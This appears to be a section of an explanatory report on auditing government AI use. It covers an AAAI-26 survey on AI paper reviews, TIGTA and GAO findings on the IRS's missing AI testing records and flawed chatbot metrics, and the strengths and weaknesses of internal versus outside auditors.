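Surveys reach more people than field studies but give less detail about what those people did. AAAI-26, an AI research conference, surveyed participants in a pilot in which AI reviewed submitted papers. Of the respondents, 46.6 percent said the AI reviews had found concerns that a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4 percent said the reviews had missed points that a human would likely have caught. Both can be true, because people and AI may miss different things. But these are opinions, and a concern that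 impressed a respondent may have been mistaken. Respondents also could not report flaws that they, the AI and the human reviewers had all overlooked.

### Whether agencies do the required checks

Auditors can ask for proof instead of relying on what staff say. Bracken (2026), in *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*, describes a September 2026 report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) on the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). TIGTA looked for testing documents for five uses of AI. One use had documents, which described numerous procedures, and the other four had none.

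IRS managers told the inspectors that staff had checked the data but that documenting the checks had not been a priority. The checks may well have taken place, but without documents an outsider cannot tell a careful check from a glance at the first few rows, and a new employee cannot repeat it. The sample of five uses is also small. Even if TIGTA had chosen them at random, the share of all such uses without testing documents could be anywhere from about 28 to 99 percent.

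The IRS agreed with the findings and said it had since adopted standard procedures. It also promised to complete impact assessments for the high-impact AI it was using as of November 2026. The White House memo had required agencies to document their safeguards by April. TIGTA had been urging the IRS to move faster since *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated* (2024), which suggests that an auditor's recommendation can take years to have an effect.

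Auditors also need to know which tools exist, because if they choose from an incomplete inventory, they will miss the tools it omits. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported in *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026) that the IRS inventory for June 2025 listed 126 active uses of AI. The public list omitted 65 of them because they were too sensitive or were exempt as research. According to the GAO's summary, even the full inventory left out some of the ways the agency was using AI, and staff cuts had left too few people with the skills to support new tools. By September 2026 the IRS had hundreds of AI uses, and Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* that the agency had not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

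Even the figures that managers use to monitor a system may go unchecked. CPA Practice Advisor's *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* describes a TIGTA audit of the IRS's online chat service, where employees take over some conversations from a chatbot. Official reports showed one employee handling 603 chats at once, although the system allows three. A single data unit test for that limit would have caught the error. MeriTalk reports that the IRS classed only 290,181 (46 percent) of 635,684 live chats in 2023 and 2024 as resolved, but the data were too poor for the auditors to establish the true rate. An agency could not use reports like these to tell whether its error checks were improving.

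When IRS staff examine a tax return that a model has selected, they find out whether it contained an error. Many agencies lack this kind of information. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) recommends feeding these results back into the models. This would show how many selections were false alarms, but not how many errors the models miss.

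### Auditors inside and outside the agency

People inside an agency have some advantages in auditing its checks. They have access to its data every day and know what the columns mean. They can also stop a letter before it goes out, while an outside auditor may arrive a year later. CrossCheck shows the value of inside knowledge, since an outsider with only the two sets of figures might have taken the 2 percent difference for an error. An internal auditor can also have real power under rules such as the IRS policy on AI, which requires independent reviews of all high-impact uses and lets the responsible official overrule a manager who says a tool is not high-impact.

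The weakness of internal auditors is that they work for the organization they check. In Robodebt, a manager kept the pilot's results from the head of the department, and the scheme continued. Route Fifty's *AI auditing AI*, a 2025 commentary by the public administration scholar Alan Shark, compares self-auditing to a fox guarding a henhouse and calls for independent auditors like those in finance. Shark expects AI to do much of the checking, with people setting the standards and interpreting the results. He warns that an AI auditor trained on similar data may have the same blind spots as the tool it audits, which is the linked-miss problem again. The commentary does not measure how many errors either kind of auditor finds.

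Outside auditors are not always independent. Deloitte was checking the system of the department that chose and paid it. Australia's Ombudsman had no such tie, yet relied on a false explanation from officials. The Dutch data protection authority did better once its inspectors looked at the system themselves. TIGTA falls between an internal and an outside auditor, since it belongs to the same department as the IRS but does not answer to IRS managers.

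An agency can use both internal checks and outside audits, because they can do different jobs. Internal staff can run the daily checks and hold doubtful cases. An outside auditor can choose a sample of decisions, obtain the original pay slips and work out each result again without relying on the agency's account of its own checks. For the four IRS uses without testing documents, someone would now have to repeat the tests to find out what they showed.
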